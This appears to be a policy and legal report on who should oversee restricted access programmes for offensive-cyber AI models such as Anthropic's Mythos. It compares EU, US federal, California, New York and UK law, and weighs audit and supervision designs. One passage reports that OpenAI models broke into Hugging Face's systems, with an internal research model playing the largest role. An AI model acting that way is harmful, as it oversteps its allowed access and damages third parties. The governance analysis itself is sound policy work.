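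The argument about priority is that a company decides whose software gets repaired first when it chooses the members. Mosk's study found that firms with Mythos more than doubled their disclosures. Mosk compares Anthropic's restrictions to an export control because they allocate a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, although a private company imposed them. Singh notes that Google could use the model to secure its browser before competitors could secure theirs, and that CrowdStrike had it while smaller security firms did not. Meta and Oracle were not among the named members, and Singh found no clear account of how Anthropic had decided what counted as critical.

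Anthropic can fairly answer that somebody has to go first and that a regulator might have chosen no better. The remaining objection is that people whose hospitals and banks depend on the choice should have some say in it through their governments, even when a company chooses well. Just Security's article on Mythos describes this as the difference between feeling relieved and being protected. OpenAI's federal proposal similarly argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and safeguards. This may not persuade readers who care only about results, but a public body could meet much of the concern by requiring companies to publish their selection criteria and give reasons for refusals, without picking any members itself.

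Finally, outsiders can't check what the companies report, including Anthropic's totals for the flaws found. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for companies that say they have a risk under control. Such a company should name the person who decides, give a date, supply a number that others can measure, and either show that someone has used or tested the power to stop or admit that nobody has. Publishing this takes little effort and reveals nothing about a model's abilities, so a company could do it without waiting for a law. But a company could also publish a number and refuse to let anyone measure it. The need for outside checks is the argument for oversight that depends least on distrust of the companies, since an honest company also gains when outsiders can confirm what it says.

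### Delay, scarce experts and leaks

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out the case for leaving control with developers, which is that they often know more than anyone else about a model's abilities and warning signs and can act before a dangerous ability spreads. This arrangement also concentrates power in a few firms. Opponents of oversight reply that involving a government would sacrifice the developers' speed and knowledge without dispersing that power.

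Delay is a serious drawback when defenders may have a head start of only six to twelve months. The main American scheme is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June. It created the label "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. It invites companies to give the government such a model 30 days before they give it to chosen "trusted partners", which makes the defenders wait. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, which would have used up half of a six-month head start, compared with a sixth for 30 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) supported that draft but still counted the delay as a real drawback. It also cited a recent three-month stretch with six model releases as a reason to doubt that CAISI could keep up.

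To address the objection about speed, OpenAI proposes a legal deadline, after which a company may release the model without penalty if CAISI has not finished its evaluation. This protects the schedule, but an understaffed evaluator would let models through unexamined. For an access programme, it is simpler to inspect while the programme runs, so that nobody has to wait for an official to read vetting files. The objection about speed still applies to approval in advance, but it has little force against continuing supervision.

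The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the AI Office had still not filled the post of lead scientific adviser, first advertised in late 2024, though it also credits the office's existing staff with rare expertise. In the United States, Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the gutting of agencies among the reasons to doubt the administration's capacity for oversight. OpenAI proposes to build up CAISI's staff, pay and secure computing first and add duties gradually. This is sensible, but a company that wants lighter rules can always say that the agency isn't ready yet. Hiring private assessors helps less than it seems to, because they recruit from the same small group of people. But a supervisor doesn't need to know how to build a model to notice that a company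 approved an applicant without checking its identity. The shortage is a good reason to begin with records and leave the hardest technical testing until later.

A public role also means more people who could leak the model or the flaws it finds, though private control doesn't guarantee against leaks either. Just Security's article on Mythos notes reports, within weeks of the launch, that unauthorised users had got into the model. A dozen inspectors would add little risk to a programme that already has thousands of users, particularly if they worked on the company's premises. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, so the companies evidently think the risk is manageable. The risk of leaks remains a strong objection to collecting full technical details of unrepaired flaws in one place,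 such as a central government list, because a thief who stole them would get every partner's weaknesses at once.

### Political use, capture and legal risk

A government that can influence access can use that influence to reward friends and punish critics. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner imagines officials secretly declaring the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats. The worry is at least as common on the right. The free-market James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. After the export order against Anthropic in June, the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quoted the libertarian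 analyst Adam Thierer, who thought the administration's priority had apparently become taking down the company.

Supporters of oversight reply that the June order shows the danger of having no settled rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, under a law meant for something else. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction. Amodei would limit the government's power to block a model to four named risks, with safeguards against favouritism. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights, the files that hold a trained model, should carry free-speech protections whether or not weights count as speech. These proposals would make abuse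 slower and easier to challenge, but a determined official could still pressure a company in private. Political misuse is therefore a strong reason to keep governments out of decisions about individual members, but a much weaker reason to deny a public body the right to inspect, since an inspector who can't admit or exclude anyone has little power to do favours.

Capture works in the opposite direction, when the industry comes to control the body that should oversee it. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath reads the executive order as a way for the White House and leading developers to control the market together. The order leaves "trusted partner" undefined, keeps the method for classifying models secret, and names only AI developers as the agencies' collaborators in designing the framework. Established firms could then shape the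 rules and use the state's authority against smaller rivals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually opposes regulation, raises a similar concern in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. It warns against arrangements that favour selected firms and adds that a government which funds, buys and uses AI is not a neutral arbiter.

Williams and Scurrell suggest borrowing protections from financial auditing, such as rotating the evaluators and protecting whistleblowers. It would also help to separate the agency that supervises a company from those that depend on its model. These measures don't remove the risk, but neither does leaving regulators out, since the company then writes all the rules itself. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues against control by either a few firms or a few agencies,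 and for putting the money and attention into faster repairs and more resilient systems. That is good advice on spending, but it doesn't settle who should check a restricted programme while one exists, and the think tank accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

The last objection is that companies will share less if what they share can be used against them. A developer that expects a fine for admitting a bad member has a reason not to write down its doubts about that member. One remedy is to bar the regulator from punishing problems that a company reports promptly, while keeping penalties for concealment. The drawback is that some careless conduct would go unpunished, and lawyers would argue over what counts as prompt. But a public role could also lead companies to share more, by reducing a legal risk they already face. Singh argues that members of Glasswing who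 exchange technical information could break American antitrust law, which forbids some agreements among competitors even when they don't fix prices. The Justice Department can reduce that risk by reviewing a planned collaboration and stating whether it intends to challenge it, as it did quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI also asks for legal certainty so that developers can share information about threats and incidents.

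### Two readings of Europe's exclusion

European commentators disagreed about why ENISA had to wait for Mythos and what the EU should do about it. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry, calls ENISA's exclusion "a rational choice". She argues that Anthropic may have stayed outside the AI Act by keeping Mythos in a closed preview. The Act carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She also blames American distrust of European allies and the EU's lack of a testing body like the UK's. Ilves would keep regulation, but she wants a secure European laboratory, agreements with trusted countries, and a restricted route through the Act that would let officials test dangerous models without broad public disclosure.

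*Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that existing law is mostly sufficient but that the EU lacks the means to apply it. It describes an authority that must ask a private American laboratory for a view of a threat to its own infrastructure as "queuing" for the technology. CEPS wants the AI Office to test models' offensive cyber abilities itself, without relying on developers' statements. It also asks who counts as a defender, since the early places went to companies as large as Amazon and Apple.

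Ilves and CEPS both want Europe to be able to test models. They disagree about whether European law helped to keep Mythos out, and later events count somewhat against Ilves, who gives the law as one of three explanations. If fear of the Act had been the main reason, it should have grown in August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, yet ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. OpenAI quickly gave ENISA its new model under the same law, and British banks also had to wait, although they are outside the EU. Legal caution may still have played some part in April, but her other two explanations fit better with the UK institute's early access and the delays over American approval. CEPS may be too confident about the law, because the Act's main duties may not cover a closed preview.

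### Voluntary or mandatory oversight in the United States

The American debate conflates two questions: whether a company must submit its model for testing, and whether the government may then stop its release. Executive Order 14409 neither requires testing nor lets the government stop a release. OpenAI would make CAISI testing compulsory for the most capable models but let the developer decide whether to release them, provided it published the findings and its response. Amodei wants compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this power to block as the sharp difference between the two companies' plans. It adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have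 to build much of it.

Among those who prefer a voluntary system, the James Madison Institute thinks CAISI's existing tests are enough without a new law. Frazier and Rozenshtein defend voluntary review because they think a government without an orderly process would improvise under pressure and overreach in its first AI-driven security crisis. The export order, which came less than three weeks after they gave this warning in May, seems to fit their prediction. But the president had already issued the executive order they were defending, and it made no visible difference. The agencies had not yet written the framework it called for, so the episode shows only that announcing a process offers no protection before the process is working.

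Advocates of binding rules think the order already provides a basis for them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that although the order rules out licensing, the same section creates a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a mandatory system would need. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* treats the order as soft law, meaning rules without enforceable penalties. Such rules are quick to write and easy to change, but if nothing firmer follows, they could lead to a decade of promises with no accountability. Just Security's article on Mythos proposes letting a regulator pause a release that crosses a threshold set in advance. Heath is less hopeful about compulsion, arguing that if Congress simply made the current process mandatory, it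 would lock in the advantages of the firms that helped to shape it.

By the autumn, "voluntary" was a poor description of the system, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI had limited a release at officials' request. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second uncertainty directly affects bodies such as ENISA. Supporters and opponents of public oversight both have reason to dislike this arrangement, since companies faced much of the pressure of a mandatory system while the public had none of the published rules or routes of appeal that a statute could provide.

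### Comparing the designs

The most careful defence of self-regulation is *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a newsletter essay by someone who helped design Meta's Oversight Board. The essay proposes turning Glasswing into an independent body that every leading developer would join. Its main precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which all American nuclear utilities joined after the Three Mile Island accident because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against them all. Safety improved markedly, though the industry then stagnated for decades. The essay draws four conditions from such cases: expert and independent assessment, real consequences for staying out, broad membership, and an outside authority that gives weight to the body's judgments. Glasswing fell well short of these conditions in April, when Anthropic ran it alone and OpenAI had a rival scheme.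 For the outside authority, the essay suggests the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it. The essay also warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel. Its precedents also involve more public oversight than they appear to. For example, FINRA, which polices American securities brokers, works under a federal regulator.

Under the other designs a public body takes part from the start, with increasing power over the company.

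| Design | Who sets the standard | What the outsider can do | Main supporters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | An industry body | Assess members and publish failures | *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* | Rivals may stay out or form a cartel |
| Voluntary partnership | Government and companies together | Test and advise | Frazier and Rozenshtein; James Madison Institute | The company can withdraw; the rules may be secret |
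| Private audit under public rules | A legislature or public body | Inspect and report to a regulator | OpenAI | The company usually pays the auditor |
| Direct supervision | A public body | Demand records and order changes | Rosenbacke and colleagues; Amodei, for releases | Scarce experts; political misuse |

The designs can be adopted in sequence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with publication by a single company, then use contracts to give an outsider the power to stop it, and finally write the arrangement into law. They examined fifty older mechanisms and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted alone. Banking supervision, for instance, started as an agreement among banks and later became binding. However, most of these mechanisms seem to have lasted, so we can't use them to estimate how often a modest first step led to nothing further.

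Aviation is the usual model for direct supervision. As Williams and Scurrell note, the authorities don't take a manufacturer's word for an aircraft's safety. They certify each type and keep checking it throughout its working life. The comparison supports an outside check on technology whose failures can kill strangers, but certification suits aircraft better than AI models. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Unlike bad weather, attackers also adapt to new safeguards. Most importantly, certifying a model would not assess the people using it, and the main risk in an access programme is that a dangerous user gets in or a careless one loses control of an account. Licensing pilots and inspecting airlines are therefore closer parallels.

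Financial auditing fits better, because an auditor examines a company's records on behalf of people who can't see them. But financial auditors have settled accounting standards and can ask a bank to confirm a balance. No comparable standard exists for how thoroughly a developer should vet a security firm. Other claims are easier to confirm. For example, an auditor could ask software makers whether a sample of reported flaws were real. Yearly audits would also be too infrequent, since Glasswing lasted only six months as a separate programme and might have ended before an auditor arrived. Williams and Scurrell warn, based on the history of auditing, that formal checks can become a ritual that produces documents without assurance.

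These failures are a reason to combine private audit with direct supervision. Private auditors could do most of the technical checking, while a public body would set the standard and could demand records at any time. The company would keep choosing members under published criteria, so politicians would not control a list of favoured firms. The public body would need far fewer specialists than one that tested every model, but enough to recognise a poor audit.

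## Establishing whether the law applies

A company can refuse to hand over its vetting files unless a law covers the company, the model and the way it supplies the model. In the EU, a regulator's lawyer would ask whether the model is capable enough to be covered, whether the company has placed it on the European market, whether an exception exempts it, and what duties remain. For Mythos Preview, capability is easy to establish, but market placement is harder because the AI Act works like a product-safety law, and a programme for a few dozen chosen partners only partly resembles a product launch.

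### Is it a systemic-risk model?

The Act's model rules cover general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models classed as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out how a model enters this class. A model qualifies if technical tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

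Since capability is hard to measure, the law also provides a shortcut. It presumes high-impact capabilities when a company used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train the model. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the European line but well under California's, which is 10^26.

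In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS found "little doubt" that Anthropic's Mythos is a systemic-risk model, since the Act's preamble names offensive cyber capabilities as a relevant risk. That seems right. OpenAI could argue that its specialised security models are too narrow to be general-purpose. But a general model with extra security training keeps most of its general abilities, and the Commission's guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as stages of a single model.

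Under Article 52, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* reproduces, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, and the Commission publishes a list of the models in the class, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself. CMS thinks the Commission could probably do so without evaluating the model, but doubts that this would have achieved much with Mythos.

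The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The list of changes skips Articles 51 to 55, so the articles on systemic-risk models did not change. The Omnibus postponed many duties to December 2027 and August 2028, but those duties apply to "high-risk AI systems", such as products that use AI for a safety function, not to general-purpose models. A company therefore could not cite the postponement to justify ignoring questions about an access programme.

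### Has the company placed it on the market?

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change this clause. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. A lawyer therefore has to show a supply, a commercial activity and a connection with the Union market. Neither definition requires a minimum number of customers or a public sale.

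Recital 97 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, mentions supply through an API, an online connection that lets a customer's software use a model on the company's computers. So a company can place a model on the market without giving anyone a copy. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product law, can be read either way on whether a limited preview counts. Under the guide, an agreement between two parties over a finished product may be enough, but units that a manufacturer supplies for testing while the product is still in production do not count.

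Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a company that builds its model into a product and sells the product has also placed the model on the market. Purely internal use is normally exempt from the duties if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. However, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the recital as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accordingly excludes these models from the internal-use exemption.

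A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a duty that the articles lack, and lawyers disagree about how far this one reaches. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for the research organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) examines arguments on both sides. He concedes that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act but offers four readings that would include them. One of the more persuasive relies on the Act's coverage of companies that put an AI system into service for their own use in the EU. This would include internal models because developers rarely use a bare model internally and instead build it into a system with tools and permissions. The reading still requires some use within the EU, which a company working only in California could deny.

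The question became more pressing after July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's report attributed the largest confirmed role to a research model used only internally. Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. The Commission also takes a broad view, telling Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around market entry.

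The Commission's statement is compatible with a narrower rule, under which the law covers only models that are placed on the market, but a company that places one there may have to account for the risks it took from pre-training onwards. The Commission's guidelines would not settle this in court. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that they are not binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A company that disagrees could take the question to the EU's courts, which have the final say on what the Act means.

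An access programme avoids part of this dispute because outside organisations use the model. The internal-use question still applies to the company's own work, such as Anthropic's scans of open-source code. To examine those scans, a regulator needs a broader reading of the Act than it would need to examine only partners' use of the model.

### Does an exception apply?

The Act has three exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. The last two exceptions end once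 the company places the model on the market. If giving a model to paying partners already counts as doing so, those exceptions no longer apply, even if the company calls the release a preview.

National security is an even weaker ground for exempting a programme of this kind. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not affect member states' own responsibility for national security. The Act also exempts AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* describes this exemption in terms of systems, while the duties discussed here apply to models. Even if a court extended the exemption to models, a programme that gives the same model to banks, software makers and power companies would not qualify, because the model would not be used exclusively for those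 purposes. A special version for one country's defence ministry might qualify, but that would not exempt the version that commercial members use.

### The duties that follow

Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A systemic-risk model brings further duties under Article 55, whose text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The company must

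- evaluate the model, including by attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may come from its development, its placing on the market or its use;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

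These duties cover much of an access programme, even though the Act never mentions one. A member that misuses the model creates a risk from its "use", so vetting members counts as a way of mitigating risk, and the AI Office can ask whether it works. The security duty covers theft of the model's weights, but Recital 115 also mentions unauthorised access and attempts to get round safety measures, which would include a stranger using a member's stolen account. The incident duty is narrower because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that caused no harm might not qualify.

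Article 55 doesn't specify whom a company must admit to its programme, and it doesn't entitle a hospital or a national agency to membership. The Act also doesn't require an AI company to tell a software maker about a flaw its model has found. A regulator can therefore use the Act to examine how the company controls the programme's risks, but not to distribute its benefits.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes these broad duties more specific. It is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in 2025 that Meta had declined. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must assess a model's systemic risks before placing it on the market and may proceed only if it finds them acceptable. The Code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which partly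 fills the gap in the Act's definition of an incident.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October, explains that signatories must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must record the allocation in their safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. This commitment is especially useful to an investigator because it allows the AI Office to ask who at Anthropic is answerable for the risks of the Cyber Verification Program, and whether anyone separate from that person checks the work.

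The AI Office can use the Code as a standard for judging signatories, but a signatory that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the law. Although Article 55(2) lets companies rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, following one does not create a presumption that they have complied. The July amendments make this limit explicit. They also remove the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, and the Commission must now assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that they meet them.

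### Mythos Preview in April 2026

When Glasswing began, most of its named partners were American companies with large operations in Europe. Anthropic announced prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for use beyond the free credits. The duties for new general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic could therefore have owed duties that nobody could yet enforce.

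The commercial part of the test looks easy to meet. Anthropic supplied a working model under agreements with other businesses and published a price list. The free credits make no difference, since the definition includes supply free of charge. Anthropic's security reasons for restricting the model don't make the supply non-commercial either, though the company could raise them in reply. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* observes that restricting the model for security reasons departed from the usual practice of reserving better models for customers who pay more.

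The connection with the EU is much less certain. If staff in Microsoft's or Google's European offices used the model with Anthropic's agreement, then Anthropic supplied it for use in the Union, and one such office would probably be enough. If the American parent companies signed the contracts and only their American staff had accounts, the case that it was supplied there is weak. No public record shows where members used the model. European customers ran software that Glasswing had made safer, but selling them that software isn't the same as supplying the model in the EU.

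A regulator might rely on another part of Article 2, which extends the Act to providers and users of AI systems outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). A list of flaws that Mythos produced in California and an engineer used in Dublin might qualify. But this clause concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models, so even if the clause applied, it might impose few useful duties. CMS considers a harder case, in which the company blocks a model in Europe but someone uses it from elsewhere to break into European computers, and finds it unclear whether the Act applies.

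Anthropic's other defence is the exception for testing before market entry, which CMS thought the company could probably use. The word "preview" and Anthropic's promise to report what it had learned support this defence. But the partners used the model to search their own products for flaws and fix them, which is what a customer would buy it to do. The exception doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", though CMS thinks Glasswing probably wasn't that kind of testing. That may be correct, because the Act defines such tests narrowly as a way to check whether a system meets its requirements. But if the partners weren't testing Mythos at all, it is hard to see why an exception for testing should cover supplying it to them.

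Whether Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the EU market probably depends on whether any member used it from a European office with Anthropic's consent. A regulator should therefore start by finding out which companies signed the agreements, where the account holders were, whether the terms forbade use in Europe, and whether Anthropic enforced them. Terms alone may not be enough. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) notes that Commission guidance on high-risk systems discusses the limits of relying on terms of use. It would also help to know whether Mythos Preview came from the same pre-training run as a model that Anthropic already sold in Europe, because the Commission could then argue that the model was on the market before Glasswing began.

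The case for applying the Act grew stronger as access widened. Anthropic didn't name the organisations that joined in June, but a single member in the EU would have given the programme the EU connection it had lacked. In August, Anthropic began selling code scans that used Mythos 5. If European businesses could buy them, recital 97 suggests that the model had been placed on the market, because Anthropic had built it into a product for sale, even though customers couldn't prompt it directly. When ENISA gained access in September, Anthropic was supplying a model within the Union, though it could still dispute whether giving a model to a public agency for defensive testing was a commercial activity.

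By the autumn, then, it would have been hard to argue that Anthropic's restricted models were wholly outside the Act if the company had any ordinary European customers for them. This conclusion is more secure for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview. This reading also leaves a gap in the Act's coverage at the start of a programme, when access is narrowest, the model is newest and a regulator knows least about it.

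### Section 3 of the American executive order

American federal law handles the early phase differently. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 applies before a company releases a model to selected partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting other officials.

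Under the framework, a developer would be able to do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property; and
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

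The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still meet the framework's terms. The period runs until the model is released to partners, not until the public launch, so release through an access programme like Glasswing would mark its end. The word "other" suggests that the government counts itself as the first trusted partner. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its large expansion of Glasswing, so the framework played no part in choosing either the original members or the June group.

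Section 3 does not bind companies, because an executive order directs federal agencies. Subsection (c) also rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a rejected hospital could not use it to demand a place, nor could a developer use it to challenge a slow review.

The clause on licensing, however, limits only what section 3 itself authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, including export controls, which the government used against Anthropic ten days later. The order therefore does not protect against compulsory measures under other statutes.

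Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model passes a classified threshold, and that there was no public consultation on it. The firm also warns that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once most competitors take part. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, companies have an incentive to join early because they may help to shape the network of trusted partners. The voluntary scheme gives the government some influence over access programmes without a legal duty, but outsiders can check very little, particularly while the framework remains unpublished.

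### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been binding since January 2026, is clearer than the AI Act about models a company does not release. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both have revenue far above that amount, but neither publishes the training compute needed to determine whether its models exceed the compute threshold.

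SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use of its models and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. So a large developer that had built a model like Mythos and shared it with no one outside the company would still have to give the state some information about it.

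Giving selected partners access to a model can trigger a further duty under SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Glasswing's members used Mythos to secure their own software, so the launch looks like a deployment, while a government testing institute's access does not. The law accepts a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, as the report if it contains the required information. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview.

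SB 53's weak point for security programmes is its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If an employee of a member company used Mythos, step by step, to shut down a port, the damage might be enormous, but the attack could fall outside that part of the definition because a human directed it. SB 53 is therefore better suited to attacks that an AI system carries out by itself than to misuse by a badly vetted user.

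SB 53 gives the state no general right to read a company's vetting files or approve its members. The company must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". For a company with billions in revenue, the risk of a public finding that it broke its own safety framework may matter more than the fine.

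New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no obligations on Glasswing during 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Both laws use published safety frameworks and address internal use. RAISE differs mainly in enforcement. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

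Both state laws could face federal opposition. A presidential order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray. Cancelling a state statute would take a court ruling or an overriding federal law, so the order alone doesn't do it.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute that places general safety duties on developers of frontier models. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but the AI Security Institute still needs developers' consent to test their models.

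Other British laws are only marginally relevant to an access programme. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. This might apply to a company that kept serving a member it believed to be an attacker, but a prosecutor would have to prove that belief, and carelessness would not be enough. The Treasury can also designate an important supplier to the financial sector as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators supervise the services it provides to banks. That power concerns the resilience of those services, so it would not let the Bank of England decide which British banks get a restricted model.

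The following table compares the position in each jurisdiction, as it applies to a model supplied only to selected organisations.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Main duties | Does the law cover a restricted programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A company places a systemic-risk model on the EU market | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; mitigate risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Yes, if it supplies members in the EU commercially. Internal use and early testing are disputed |
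| United States, federal order | The NSA finds that a model passes a classified cyber threshold | None. Companies may offer early access and choose partners with the government | The framework is designed for such programmes, but joining is voluntary |
| California | A developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a risk framework and transparency reports; report incidents; send summaries on internal use | Yes, and some duties apply before any outsider has access |
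| New York, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Probably, on terms close to California's |
| United Kingdom | No trigger specific to frontier models | No general duties for frontier developers; criminal and sector laws still apply | No. Public testing depends on agreement |

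## Getting access to the model and testing it

A public body with legal authority over a company may be unable to run the company's model. It can seek access by joining the access programme as a user, testing the model under an agreement with the company, or demanding access under a law. The choice affects what the body sees, what it can publish and who can end its access.

### Three routes to a model

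A public body that joins as a user gets roughly the same access as a bank or software maker in the programme. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A member can therefore see how the model handles a request to write an exploit, which an ordinary customer can't. But it sees only the outputs of the configuration the company supplies, not the company's internal records. ENISA has this kind of access to Mythos 5.

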